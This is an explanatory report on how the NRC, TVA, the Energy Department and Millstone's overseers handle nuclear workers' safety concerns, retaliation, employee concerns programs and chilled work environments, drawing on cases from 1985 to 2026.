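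Few complaints end in an NRC finding. By April 30, 2025, the NRC had substantiated none of the discrimination concerns from 2024, though most of those that merited investigation were still open. It had closed 26% of the cases with a prima facie showing, and in 83% of the closed cases the worker had withdrawn after an offer of mediation or investigation. Some of these workers may have found other jobs or given up.

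The NRC believes that mediation repairs the damage to a workplace faster than an investigation does, and about half of mediated cases have historically settled. But when a case settles, the NRC never rules on what happened, so colleagues who watched the dismissal may go on believing that the technician lost her job for speaking up.

### What the NRC recommends

The 2005 guidance, formally Regulatory Issue Summary 2005-18, is the NRC's fullest advice on preventing such cases. The agency based it on practitioners' experience, gathered from inspections of troubled programs, reviews of successful ones, and discussions with trainers and with lawyers for both employers and whistleblowers. The NRC warned that adopting the practices might not improve anything without further effort by a site's managers.

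Training for managers is near the top of the NRC's expectations. Managers should learn what the law protects, how to listen, and why it matters to hide the identity of anyone who raises a concern. They should also learn to notice when a production or maintenance target is making them less receptive to concerns, and to recognize signs that staff are afraid to raise them. Employees need training too, for example in checking that the person who receives their concern has understood it.

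The NRC also wants managers to keep anyone who raises a concern informed, especially when an answer will take longer than expected. In its view, the most effective systems can update even people who want to stay anonymous. A plant could, for instance, give each person a reference number to quote later. Employees who think the answer is wrong should be able to appeal. An employee concerns program may also benefit organizations large enough to support one.

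Contractors do much of the work at a nuclear plant, as Thiokol did for the shuttle, and the NRC holds the plant's owner responsible for how those contractors treat their staff. If a contractor retaliates, the NRC may act against both companies, taking into account how well the owner supervised the contractor. The guidance therefore suggests that owners check contractors' training, follow up their investigations, and sometimes review their planned layoffs. An investigation by The Tributary, a Florida news outlet, and the Tampa Bay Times described a 2017 case in which a regional vice president of the utility Florida Power & Light canceled a contract worker's job after the worker questioned how many radiation detectors staff needed to wear during refueling. The case ended in a federal fine.

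The most unusual recommendation is that senior managers review a dismissal or demotion before it happens. They would ask the four questions of the retaliation test, and also whether the action fits the company's normal practice and the person's earlier appraisals. If the answers trouble them, they can pause the action while they investigate. In the technician's case, a reviewer would have seen in early March that a worker with good appraisals was about to lose her job a month after reporting a violation.

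A lawful dismissal can also frighten people, so the NRC suggests explaining it to the workforce as far as privacy allows. Employers objected to parts of this approach in 1995. Commenters on the draft policy wanted employers to decide whether to use holding periods, without that choice affecting whether the NRC thought they had acted reasonably. Review by senior managers can stop a vindictive supervisor, but it offers little protection if staff fear the senior managers themselves.

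### What a rise in reports can mean

An employer can't observe fear directly, so the NRC suggests several indirect measures. One compares the number of allegations made to the NRC with the number of concerns staff raise inside the company. Others are the share of concerns raised anonymously, the size and age of the backlog, and how many serious problems staff find before an inspector or a breakdown reveals them. The NRC cautions that no single measure is enough and that none has a fixed threshold for an unhealthy workplace.

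For example, suppose two plants each start with 40 internal concerns and four allegations to the NRC a year. At plant A, a new manager begins answering concerns within weeks, and staff report more concerns both internally and to the NRC. At plant B, a manager humiliates an operator in a meeting, and staff stop raising concerns internally.

| | Both plants, first year | Plant A, second year | Plant B, second year |
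|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns raised inside the plant | 40 | 100 | 16 |
| Allegations to the NRC | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Internal concerns per NRC allegation | 10 | 12.5 | 2 |
| Internal concerns that are anonymous | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Internal concerns open after 90 days | 25% | 10% | 50% |

NRC allegations double at both plants, so anyone who sees only that figure can't tell the plants apart. The internal figures show the difference clearly, but the company holds them. If Plant B's staff became afraid of calling the NRC too, allegations would fall back to four or fewer, which would look like an improvement even though the plant had become worse.

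Surveys and interviews can help because they reach employees who have reported nothing. The NRC recommends that someone independent of the group being surveyed or interviewed conduct them, and that the company share the results with staff. It also suggests interviewing departing employees, who may mention things they were uncomfortable raising while employed. But employees who are afraid to report concerns may not trust a survey either.

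The NRC uses its own allegation counts mainly to decide which sites to examine more closely. It takes the median number of allegations from onsite sources, meaning current and former employees and contractors and anonymous callers, and multiplies it by a factor that depends on the size of the plant. In 2024 the median was three, and the NRC reviewed a two-reactor site if it had more than three times the median, which meant ten or more allegations. The NRC has to adjust for size because big projects bring in many workers. The two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia produced 24, 38 and 28 onsite allegations in 2020, 2021 and 2022, then five and four in the next two years as construction ended.

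### Saint Lucie and Quad Cities in 2024

Two sites crossed the threshold in 2024. Onsite allegations rose from four to 20 at Saint Lucie, a Florida Power & Light plant, and from three to 11 at Quad Cities in Illinois. Inspectors then reached opposite conclusions about the two sites.

At Quad Cities they held interviews and focus groups with 179 people and judged the work environment adequate. The plant's concerns office had also received more nuclear safety concerns than in the year before, so reports had risen both inside the plant and at the NRC, as they had at plant A. Only one allegation described a chilled work environment, the NRC's term for a place where fear of raising concerns has spread beyond an isolated case. That allegation was anonymous and too vague to evaluate.

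Saint Lucie was closer to plant B. In a routine inspection completed in June 2024, the NRC interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection. They felt free to raise concerns, though most were hesitant to take a nuclear safety concern to the employee concerns program. A separate team interviewed about 75 people in the operations department, which runs the reactors. It concluded that senior managers' behavior had created a chilled work environment, and that most operators would not use their chain of command to raise nuclear safety concerns. An inspector who interviewed only the first 12 people could have missed the problem in operations.

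According to the inspection report, quoted in The Tributary, staff widely knew of incidents in which senior managers' reactions to safety concerns "could be perceived as retaliation". Operators were reluctant to take concerns above their direct supervisors and believed that top officials cared only about production. Some feared that the company might record their computers' addresses if they filed anonymous complaints online, so they passed their concerns through a union representative instead.

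By the NRC's count, only 4% of Saint Lucie's onsite allegations were anonymous, although The Tributary described the surge in complaints to the NRC as anonymous. Most came from employees whose names the NRC knew. A low share of anonymous reports can be a sign of trust, but here the employees' trust was in the regulator. The plant's own concerns office had noticed more concerns from operations, but it had seen no discrimination complaints in a year when the NRC received six.

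Seven of the allegations the NRC received about Saint Lucie in 2024 included at least one concern that it substantiated, according to its *Reactor Allegations Substantiated by CY Received*. It substantiated none of the six discrimination concerns. Saint Lucie doesn't appear in the NRC's *Reactor Discrimination Allegations by CY Received*, which covers complaints with a prima facie showing from January 2022 to June 2026. So the plant's workforce feared retaliation even though no case of it had been proven, and a regulator that only enforced the law against retaliation would have found nothing to act on.

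The formal consequences were still slight. When the NRC concludes that a workplace is chilled and needs correcting, it typically sends a chilling-effect letter to make sure the employer is restoring people's freedom to raise concerns. It sent no such letters in 2024. A Florida Power & Light spokesperson told reporters that inspectors had cited no violations because the company was already working on the problem, and pointed to the plant's green rating, the best available. The NRC (2025) concluded that Saint Lucie had operated safely throughout 2024. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, replied that "grade inflation" had made green ratings less meaningful.

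Inspectors returned in December 2024 to check the company's corrections. They came back in March 2025, interviewed 29 people, mostly from operations, and found no new safety culture issues. Allegations rose from 4 in 2023 to 21 in 2024, then fell to 3 in 2025, with another 2 by June 2026, according to the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*. These counts include allegations from sources outside the plant.

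This may be a recovery, but allegations dropped just as sharply after a bad year at other plants, from 15 to 3 at South Texas and from 10 to 3 at River Bend. They also fell from 11 to 3 at Quad Cities, where inspectors had found no chilled environment. A lower count often follows an unusually high one, whatever the managers do. The interviews in March are better evidence than the count, although finding no new problem doesn't show that operators trust their senior managers again.

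### The national picture to mid-2026

The NRC received 268 allegations in 2023 and 261 in 2024 across all the facilities it oversees, well above the numbers for 2020 to 2022. Chilling-effect concerns fell by 40% in 2024. The NRC substantiated 18% of reactor allegations that year, and its five-year average substantiation rate for individual reactor concerns was about 22%. A concern that the NRC did not substantiate may still have been honest and worth checking.

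The NRC's tables for later years give counts by site. The 22 reactor sites with at least one allegation in every year had a total of 96 in 2024, 79 in 2025 and 42 in the first half of 2026. Saint Lucie accounts for the whole decline from 2024 to 2025, because the other 21 sites had 75 allegations in 2024 and 76 in 2025. These sites are not a representative sample, but their counts show no sign of a broad change in either direction.

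Very few allegations lead to formal action. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response* covers violations, orders and chilling-effect letters resulting from allegations received between January 2022 and June 2026. It lists three reactor sites, with one allegation each. The NRC also acts on violations it learns of in other ways. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) counts 71 escalated (more serious) enforcement actions in 2025 and 73 in 2024, for violations of every kind.

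### Whether the expectation should be a rule

The NRC considered SCWE training for managers valuable but did not make it compulsory. In 1999 it received a petition for a rule on such training, which it denied in April 2004. About a year before the denial, the commissioners had told their staff to write guidance that emphasized training managers, and the NRC issued it in 2005 as voluntary advice.

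There are reasonable arguments for keeping an SCWE an expectation rather than a requirement. The NRC's licensees range from reactor operators to firms with a handful of employees, where a hotline and an appeals process would make no sense. Retaliation is already illegal, and one commenter on the 1995 draft argued that the NRC needed no new policy if it enforced existing law with civil and criminal penalties. A regulator also cannot order people to feel unafraid, and a company faced with such an order might put its effort into documents that satisfy inspectors.

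The record since 1996 weakens this case. Nine years after the policy statement, the NRC wrote in new guidance that it was still finding weak environments "at all types of facilities". It also promised that inspectors would not use the guidance to judge plants, so an employer could ignore the advice at little risk. The objection about feelings also applies much less to specific duties. An inspector can check whether managers attended a course, whether employees received an answer, and whether anyone reviewed a dismissal beforehand. A rule could exempt small firms.

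A training rule would help supervisors who don't know that an angry reply can stop a whole shift from raising concerns. It would do much less for managers who know this but care more about keeping the reactor running, which is how operators at Saint Lucie saw their managers. That plant also had a concerns program, but most of the non-operations staff whom inspectors interviewed hesitated to use it. The stronger argument for a rule is that it would let the NRC penalize a chilled workplace without first proving retaliation against a particular person. The NRC can already impose duties on a single plant by order, as it did at Millstone in Connecticut in 1996, but it did so only after trust there had collapsed.

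### The overhaul under Executive Order 14300

The NRC is generally moving toward fewer rules. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the agency to rewrite its regulations. LexBlog's *Up & Atom* described the changes that followed as a "deregulatory sprint". The changes it lists concern matters such as licensing hearings.

In the summer of 2026, the ban on retaliation was still in force in the federal regulations for fuel facilities (as of July) and certain waste repositories (as of August), and the NRC was still publishing its allegation counts. The status of section 50.7 is uncertain because it is in Part 50, which the agency proposed to amend that July. Even if the NRC removed the section, workers would keep their right to go to the Labor Department, because that right comes from section 211, an act of Congress. The 1996 policy and the 2005 guidance are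 not backed by a statute, and the NRC could withdraw them without changing any regulation.

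## Employee concerns programs: a route around the line manager

When the NRC interviewed staff at the Saint Lucie nuclear plant in 2024, most of those outside the operations department were hesitant to take a nuclear safety concern to the plant's employee concerns program (ECP). An ECP is an office outside line management for people who would rather not raise a concern with their supervisor, or who have done so without getting it resolved. Its investigators know the plant and can look at a suspect valve the same afternoon. But staff know that the investigators work for the company whose managers they may have to criticize.

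### What an ECP does that other offices don't

Most faults at a nuclear plant go into the corrective action program, a log in which anyone can enter a problem, from a leaking valve to a missing signature. Managers then assign somebody to fix it. This works for most problems, but not for someone whose concern is about those managers.

An employee concerns program (ECP) investigates a concern and reaches a finding. A hotline only delivers a concern, and somebody still has to investigate it. A human resources department handles pay and discipline, and may have helped prepare the dismissal that an employee is complaining about. An ombudsman usually helps people settle a dispute informally, without ruling on who was right.

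Small practical details affect whether employees use a concerns program. For example, the NRC advises companies to put the program's office where staff can find it, but not where everyone can see who walks in.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, has its own guidance on ECPs, NEI 97-05. The NRC (2004) dates the first revision to January 2002 and reports that industry representatives wanted the industry, not the NRC, to write any such guidance. NRC staff agreed that NEI 97-05 contained important elements, but it concentrated on ECPs at power plants, and they wanted guidance for every kind of licensee and every way of raising a problem. Neither document is binding, so the details of an ECP depend largely on the procedure the company adopts.

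### One concern, from report to closure

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Hanford Site-Wide Employee Concerns Program Procedure* (2024) is unusually specific. It covers the department's own employee concerns program and its contractors' programs at Hanford, a site in Washington State that once made plutonium for nuclear weapons. The contractors are now cleaning up the site.

Suppose a pipefitter at Hanford learns that a welder with an expired qualification made several joints on a pipe that carries radioactive waste, and that somebody changed a date in the records to hide it. The case is invented, but Quality Technology Company's *ERT Investigation Report* covers a very similar concern from the 1980s at Watts Bar, a nuclear plant in Tennessee.

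1. She reports it. The department encourages employees to try their managers first, since that is usually quickest. Her supervisor tells her the paperwork is in order, so she calls her company's ECP. She could also have called the department's. Only the ECP has her name, but the supervisor will remember who asked about the welds.
2. ECP staff judge how urgent the concern is. An imminent danger requires a response within 24 hours, a serious condition an evaluation within three working days, and a lesser hazard an evaluation within 20. In the two more urgent classes, staff immediately tell the line manager or the safety office. They can leave out her name, though the manager may guess it. If they wrongly class the welds as a lesser hazard, the pipe could stay in use for four weeks before anyone looks at it.
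3. An ECP employee opens a numbered case and records her name, her evidence and the outcome she wants. Where possible he also gets her agreement to the written wording, because a summary such as "welding records incomplete" could send the investigator after the wrong question. He explains that only people who need her name should receive it. Under the department's *Confidentiality Statement* (2023), she may lose this protection if she does something likely to reveal her identity, such as telling the whole crew.
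4. The ECP decides who will investigate. It normally keeps safety concerns, but it may refer a technical question to a specialist or to the contractor responsible. Her immediate supervisor may not investigate unless she agrees. If the inquiry needs her own department's expertise, the job goes to someone above the supervisor, who is still a line manager. The ECP might instead transfer the altered record to the department's inspector general as possible fraud. It would then close its own case, might pass on her name, and would have no duty to follow what happened next.
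5. The investigator interviews people, reads the welding records and inspects the pipe. The report should omit her name unless it is needed. But if only two people had seen the original record, the questions alone may identify her. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federally owned power company that runs Watts Bar, tells supervisors to warn people of this risk beforehand. The advice comes from a handbook for its non-nuclear staff that Shuttleworth (2019), an NRC official, circulated as *TVA ECP booklet*.
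6. She hears the result. If she offers new information, staff consider whether to look again. If she is dissatisfied, they tell her where else she can go, but the procedure gives her no appeal within the ECP. A finding of "not substantiated" means only that the investigator found too little evidence, so the welds could still be bad.

Even if the investigator agrees with her, the ECP cannot order anyone to replace the welds. It gives managers its findings and recommendations, and they have to devise and carry out the correction. The department's *A simplified overview of the Employee Concerns Program (ECP) process* lists advising management and closing the concern as the last two steps. She could therefore receive a letter closing her case before the bad welds have been replaced.

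### An outsider keeps the names: Watts Bar in 1985

While building Watts Bar in 1985, TVA went much further to hide the identity of people with concerns. It hired an outside firm, Quality Technology Company, to interview about 5,000 employees, as described in the NRC's *Inspection of Watts Bar Nuclear Plant Employee Concerns Program* (1985). The firm also ran a hotline. Because everyone was interviewed, attending an interview, unlike calling a hotline, didn't suggest that an employee had a concern.

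The firm kept a confidential file on each concern. Neither TVA nor its Nuclear Safety Review Staff, the internal group responsible for the program, could see these files. Before giving documents to TVA, the firm removed anything that might identify the employee. In one Quality Technology Company report, about an engineer allegedly told not to write up lost documents, the entry for people contacted reads "Confidential".

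This secrecy could make concerns harder to investigate. The NRC warned that removing identifying details from a report might misrepresent the original concern. For example, a pipefitter's complaint about one joint could become a general remark about welding, which an inspector would struggle to check. Anonymous reports were even harder to follow up. A TVA *Employee Concern Assignment Request* records an anonymous letter that claimed the backup diesel generators at another plant, Browns Ferry, had inadequate margins but gave no further information.

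The firm or the safety review staff generally investigated concerns that might affect safety, but TVA's line managers decided how to correct any problems. The firm and the review staff could ask for more work or a different correction, and the firm notified the employee only when both were satisfied. They had more influence than if they could only make recommendations, but they still couldn't order a repair.

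The arrangement was weakest for complaints of harassment and intimidation, where employees had most to fear. Those complaints went to TVA's Office of the General Counsel. Even an employee who trusted the interviewer completely could have the complaint passed to lawyers whose job was to defend TVA.

In July 1985 the NRC examined the program and found its procedures and independence generally adequate. It planned two more inspections, one when TVA's managers had acceptably answered about 40% of the concerns and another when they had answered most of them. Inspectors would sample about a fifth of the reports on possible safety matters and check some of the finished work themselves.

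The Los Angeles Times (1995) later reported 6,000 safety complaints at Watts Bar and a five-year halt in work, though it dated the halt to 1980, well before these interviews. TVA grouped its employees' concerns into eight categories, including welding, engineering and relations with management. To explain why there were so many concerns, TVA pointed to its organization before 1986, when lines of responsibility were seldom clear and often shifted. Not knowing who was responsible for a fault would have given employees good reason to report it to anyone who asked.

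### Degrees of independence

Companies often describe an ECP as independent because it sits outside line management, but that is only one of several aspects of independence. The Watts Bar program and the current Hanford rules differ on the others.

| | Watts Bar program, 1985 | Hanford ECPs, 2024 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | An outside firm, under TVA's safety review staff | A manager who reports to a senior executive |
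| Who pays | TVA | The contractor, or the department for its own ECP |
| Who can see the reporter's name | The outside firm only | ECP staff and others who need to know |
| Who handles claims of retaliation | TVA's lawyers | Usually the ECP |
| Who decides on the correction | Line managers, subject to challenge | Line managers, after recommendations |
| Who checks the program | The NRC | The department, at least every two years |

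Neither arrangement is more independent in every respect. Watts Bar protected employees' names better, while Hanford normally keeps retaliation claims with the ECP. In both, the organization under investigation may be paying for the inquiry, so an outside firm can lose its contract or an in-house manager can lose a promotion.

The Hanford rules also require the ECP manager to have direct access to the head of the organization and freedom to decide how to resolve concerns. That helps if a department manager is blocking an inquiry, but much less if staff fear the head of the organization, or if the head doesn't want bad news just before a regulator's decision.

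### When the concerns office is afraid: Watts Bar in 2016

By 2016 TVA had an in-house ECP with one employee at each nuclear plant. On January 4 of that year, TVA's inspector general, who is separate from its management, received a hotline complaint that operators at Watts Bar were working in a chilled and hostile environment. He investigated and passed information to the NRC, which told TVA on March 23 that operators did not feel free to raise safety concerns through every available route.

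The inspector general then examined the group that contained the ECP. In May and June his staff interviewed all four ECP employees, and three said they did not feel free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation, according to the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Work Environment for Nuclear Oversight* (2016). Two of the four feared retaliation even for raising a nuclear safety or quality concern, though all four said they would still report one.

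Quality assurance staff, who check the plant's work and belonged to the same group, were far less fearful, and 30 of 33 felt free to raise concerns. The four ECP staff were the whole program below its senior manager, so sampling error isn't the issue. The more useful finding is that two of the four believed others had influenced their work, and one had felt pressure to change a report. An operator who visited the Watts Bar office would have met just one person, who might have been as worried as the operator.

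The inspector general also hired NTD Consulting Group, a firm of nuclear specialists, to examine how TVA had handled the matter. In the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *NTD Consulting Group, LLC's Assessment of Tennessee Valley Authority's Evaluation* (2017), the consultants traced how an inquiry can lose its independence after it has begun:

- TVA commissioned outside investigators to look into the work environment.
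- The ECP told them what they could and could not put in their report.
- The ECP, not the investigators, wrote the executive summary. There it used the phrase "degraded work environment" instead of the NRC's term, "chilled work environment".
- TVA's lawyers had asked the ECP to avoid the NRC's term.
- TVA used the milder phrase in its own analysis, which denied that the environment was chilled.

The wording mattered because the NRC expects a company to correct a chilled work environment, but a "degraded" one has no regulatory meaning. NTD also reported that managers had kept findings out of other reports. One reason given was that a safety culture problem might stop the plant's second reactor from getting its license. TVA had not audited the ECP at Watts Bar for three years, and an audit might have caught the interference.

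TVA's chief executive, Bill Johnson, told the Associated Press (2017) that the company had never contested the NRC's finding and had spent a year working on the problem. He said the report was out of date and that NTD had only reviewed information secondhand. He couldn't say whether TVA had dictated the content of outside reports. NTD did work mostly from documents and from more than 400 interviews that others had conducted. But the NRC had independently reached several of the same conclusions, including that managers at the site did not judge their own culture critically enough.

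The NRC had already ordered TVA to improve in 2009, after investigations at Browns Ferry, one of which found that TVA had demoted a mechanic for raising a safety concern. In March 2017 the NRC reported that TVA had failed to carry out some of that order's requirements and had given the agency inaccurate information about its compliance. After mediation in June 2017, the NRC issued a new order with an extensive list of corrections, according to the Southeast Compact Commission's *Public Meeting Held re Safety Concerns at Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant*. TVA was still briefing the agency on its progress in October 2018.

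One of TVA's older safeguards did work. In 1986, TVA promised the NRC that its inspector general would periodically review the employee concerns program (ECP), according to a report by the TVA Office of the Inspector General. Thirty years later, the inspector general's staff asked the ECP's employees whether they were afraid. TVA's managers questioned the inspector general's authority to review events at Watts Bar, which suggests that he had more independence than the ECP did.

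### Whose side is the office on?

Whistleblower advocates object that an ECP gathers information for the employer's legal defense. An employee who complains of retaliation gives the company early notice of a possible lawsuit, along with the evidence and the names of witnesses. The company's lawyers may then prepare their case before the employee has hired a lawyer.

Practitioners reply that nobody can correct a fault without facts, and that the office works for neither side. The Energy Department's confidentiality form for people who bring concerns describes the ECP as "an advocate for resolution", not for the employee or the employer. Companies also have a reason to want an honest office. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, observed in 1997 that a utility's response to concerns affects how much regulators trust the utility when employees make allegations.

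The reply is fair to many of the people who do this work, but it addresses only their motives, and the objection is also about who controls the files. Even a neutral investigator's notes can help the company if its lawyers can read them. TVA's history supports the advocates on this point, since lawyers received the harassment complaints in 1985 and influenced the ECP's vocabulary three decades later. A company that wants to look trustworthy to the NRC may also soften a report instead of fixing the problem.

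A slow inquiry can also run down the time an employee has to file a retaliation complaint. Hanford's target for concerns unrelated to health or safety is 90 working days, or about 126 calendar days. At a commercial nuclear plant, an inquiry of that length would use up more than two-thirds of the 180 days allowed for a complaint to the Labor Department.

### Hanford and the open dissenter

An ECP has less to offer when managers already know who raised the concern. Walter Tamosaitis was a senior engineer for URS, a subcontractor on the plant Bechtel was building at Hanford to treat radioactive waste. URS removed him from the project in July 2010, just after he raised a list of unresolved technical issues. Like Rodney Rocha during Columbia's last flight, he needed someone with power over the project more than he needed confidentiality.

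Tamosaitis took his case to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that advises the Energy Department on safety at its nuclear sites. The board concluded in Recommendation 2011-1 that the project's safety culture was flawed and that managers had discouraged technical dissent. It could not order the department to act, but it published its findings and the department had to respond. The companies denied retaliating. In 2015 the new owner of URS settled his lawsuit for $4.1 million, five years after he lost his post.

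In 2016 GAO criticized the Energy Department for relying on contractors, who have an interest in a good result, to assess their own openness to concerns. Under the department's 2024 procedure, contractors may still assess their own ECPs, but only in addition to the department's reviews. The department must examine a new program within a year of approving its plan and then at least every two years.

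Hanford also has the Hanford Concerns Council, which brings contractor managers and whistleblower advocates together to mediate serious disputes. This partly answers the objection about whose side the office is on, because someone represents the employee's interests in the mediation. But the council depends on the contractor's willingness to take part.

### What the figures can show

TVA's staff often took their concerns outside the company. The NRC received 34 allegations about Watts Bar in 2016, more than about any other US plant. Sixteen came in the last four months, after TVA had begun its corrections. *TVA's Nuclear Allegators*, an undated post by the Union of Concerned Scientists, counts 31 allegations about the plant in one year and attributes 30 to workers. Like other allegation counts, the late rise could be a good or a bad sign, but either way many staff did not consider an internal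 answer enough.

Surveys measure trust more directly. In a 2013 survey that compared TVA's plants with the rest of the industry, Watts Bar and Sequoyah ranked in the bottom quarter for their ECPs, according to NTD's report, while Browns Ferry ranked in the second-best quarter. A year earlier, TVA's own analysis had found that staff at Browns Ferry did not see the ECP's people as competent and trustworthy. Either trust there recovered quickly or the two methods measured different things. The three plants belonged to one company, so a written policy alone doesn't explain the differences between them.

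The most useful figures would be the share of concerns that an ECP substantiates, the share that lead to a correction, and how satisfied the people who raised them are. The NRC recommends checking satisfaction periodically. At Hanford, ECPs can record whether they substantiated each concern and what action followed, and contractors give the department summary data on request. The procedure doesn't require them to publish those figures or to ask employees whether they would use the office again.

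## Outside oversight of a failed program: Millstone, 1996 to 1999

Millstone, a three-reactor plant in Waterford, Connecticut, already had a concerns program in the early 1990s, but many of its staff took their concerns to the NRC instead. Between 1996 and 1999 the NRC made the plant's operator, Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, rebuild the program while an outside firm watched. This is probably the best-documented repair of a concerns program that staff distrusted, because the company, the firm and the NRC tried to measure it and discussed the results at public meetings.

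### Five years of internal reviews

The company had known what was wrong since at least August 1991, when one of its task groups blamed a lack of respect and trust between employees and managers. In May 1995 a contractor reported that the old culture had partly survived, and in January 1996 another internal review found many of the same problems. This history comes from *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998), which the head of the NRC's staff wrote for its commissioners.

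The reviews also explained why so little had changed. Managers tended to punish people who raised safety concerns and found it hard to admit mistakes. They had not carried out earlier recommendations in a coordinated way, and executives had given the concerns program little support. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company* (1996) cites an NRC group that looked back over ten years and found that the agency had received an average of 42 allegations a year about Millstone. Saint Lucie, where inspectors found a chilled work environment in 2024, had half as many that year, though it has two reactors and Millstone had three.

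George Galatis, a senior engineer, was the best-known of Millstone's dissatisfied employees. From 1992 he objected that Unit 1's crews routinely moved the whole reactor core into the spent fuel pool during refueling, which the plant's safety documents treated as exceptional. He made no progress with his managers and petitioned the NRC in August 1995. That fall, NRC investigators identified potential violations in the unit's refueling practices and in how it cooled the pool. Galatis appeared on the cover of Time magazine in March 1996.

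Unit 1 shut down for a planned refueling that November and never restarted. The company shut Units 2 and 3 in February and March 1996 after finding faults in safety equipment. In June the NRC put Millstone in a category of plants that could restart only with the commissioners' authorization. The site was producing no electricity when the agency issued its order on the treatment of employees that October.

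### The order of October 24, 1996

An order in August had already made the company hire outsiders to check its engineering corrections. The October order dealt with its employees, in four clauses:

1. Within 60 days, the company had to submit a plan for examining employees' safety concerns and preventing retaliation, and begin to carry it out. The plan had to address the causes that the recent reviews had identified. No reactor could restart before the company had done this.
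2. Within 30 days, the company had to propose an independent overseer for the NRC to approve. The overseer would do its own technical reviews, audit the handling of concerns and investigate alleged retaliation where necessary. It had to report at least quarterly to the company and the NRC at the same time, and the company had to respond to every recommendation.
3. If someone brought a safety concern to the overseer, it had to encourage that person to try the company and, failing that, the NRC. If the person refused both, the overseer had to accept the concern and forward it to the NRC. It had to protect the person's identity, but could not withhold it from the NRC.
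4. Oversight would continue until the company's performance satisfied the NRC that it had corrected the conditions behind the order.

Under a requirement known as concurrent reporting, the overseer reported to Millstone's managers and the regulator at the same time, so managers could not soften a formal finding before the regulator saw it. TVA later exploited the lack of such a safeguard at Watts Bar, where its concerns program shaped what outside investigators reported. But concurrent reporting did not cover conversations, and Millstone's overseer talked to managers constantly.

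The third clause kept the overseer from permanently replacing the company's own channels. But it did little for an employee who distrusted both the company and the NRC, because the NRC would still receive the concern, along with the employee's name if the overseer knew it.

The fourth clause placed the burden of proof on managers. The company had to show that its staff could raise concerns safely, and the overseer stayed until it did. The night before the Challenger launch, by contrast, engineers had felt obliged to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

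### How the overseer stayed independent

The company chose and paid its overseer, Little Harbor Consultants, which gave the consultants a reason to please the company. The NRC tried to reduce this risk before approving them. The order excluded anyone directly involved in the activities under review. NRC staff checked each team member's résumé for earlier work on Millstone projects and interviewed each one at length by telephone. They also asked both companies to certify under oath that Little Harbor and its people were financially independent of the operator. The NRC approved Little Harbor conditionally in April 1997 and formally that August.

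The team knew the subject well. Its leader had chaired a review team at the Comanche Peak plant in Texas, and another member had coordinated the employee concerns program at the South Texas plant. A third, Billie Garde, told the commissioners at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Meeting on Status of Third Party Oversight* (1999) that she had followed the NRC's handling of harassment complaints for 15 years and had often criticized it. Employees who thought the NRC was too close to the industry therefore had little reason to see her as the NRC's ally.

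Little Harbor's contract also barred it from working at any site of Northeast Utilities, the operator's parent company, for 12 months after the order closed. According to *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company* (Travers, 1999), the bar was meant to stop the firm from writing overly positive reports in the hope of future work.

As the order neared its end, the company asked to relax the bar so that it could hire Little Harbor for periodic assessments. Travers, who had succeeded Callan, did not object. He wrote that Little Harbor had been appropriately critical for 20 months and that several local people wanted it to stay in some capacity. Little Harbor agreed to make quarterly visits on condition that the public and the NRC received its reports at the same time as management. It also promised to keep a toll-free number for anyone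 with a concern about Millstone.

These were sensible terms, and there is no sign that the prospect of more work had influenced the earlier reports. But such a bar works only if the overseer expects the client to keep to it. The next firm in Little Harbor's position would know that the client and the regulator might waive the bar if both were satisfied, which would restore much of the incentive it was supposed to remove.

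### A larger office, an employee panel and a review board

The company asked a task force of volunteers from its salaried staff, the union and the contractors to design the new program. The task force's plan contained more than 130 actions. Little Harbor thought the approach adequate, but objected in May 1997 that the plan did not cover everything in the order or include clear criteria for success. The company then revised the plan.

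Before the order, three or four people had worked full-time on employee concerns. By April 1998 there were about 25, about 15 of them contractors. The new office received, sorted and investigated concerns in much the same stages as other concerns programs, but it kept people's names confidential even if they had not asked it to. In July 1997 Little Harbor reported that the office was not following its own manual, was not resolving concerns consistently, and had lost some employees' confidence. By December Little Harbor judged that the company was running the program effectively.

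An Employee Concerns Oversight Panel, made up mainly of workers and supervisors from across the site, monitored the concerns office and reported to the head of the company's nuclear business. It surveyed about 300 people each quarter and ran quick surveys after controversial events to see whether those events had frightened anyone. The company required the panel's approval before a restart, an unusual power for employees, but the panel struggled to use it well at first. Most members served part-time until October 1997, and in August 1998 NRC evaluators still thought the panel had taken on more than it could do.

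The Executive Review Board was the most distinctive part of the program. Before a manager could suspend, demote, dismiss or formally reprimand an employee or a contract worker, the board had to consider whether the action might be retaliation or have a chilling effect. In December 1997, its four members were the vice president of operations, the director of human resources, the manager of contracts and the manager responsible for the safety conscious work environment. The employee panel's chairman and a company lawyer also attended.

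The board dealt with more than 734 cases in 1998, about 14 a week. That number doesn't measure how often it changed a decision. The NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, asked the company for an example of a changed decision. John Carlin, the vice president who chaired the board, described a case from that week in which a contract manager had picked who would leave a project without following the agreed procedure. The board sent the decision back. The NRC's 2005 guidance later recommended a similar review to all nuclear employers.

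Everyone on the board worked for the company. If top executives had wanted to force someone out, the main obstacle would have been the employee panel's chairman, who attended the board's meetings but was not one of its four members.

### Suspected retaliation while the overseer was on site

The company created the review board, which was not part of the original plan, after two disciplinary cases in the summer of 1997. Little Harbor was already working at the site by then.

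In July the company disciplined current and former members of the training department, which led to allegations of discrimination and of a chilling effect on others. In July and August it took action against two contract workers in the group responsible for motor-operated valves. Little Harbor investigated both cases itself. The company later decided that its treatment of the two contract workers was inappropriate, reversed it and took remedial steps.

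The order, the resident overseer and the risk of a longer shutdown did not prevent suspected retaliation. The managers who took the action may not have thought of it as retaliation. The company concluded that its supervisors and managers did not know enough about the law that protects employees, and it developed training for all of them.

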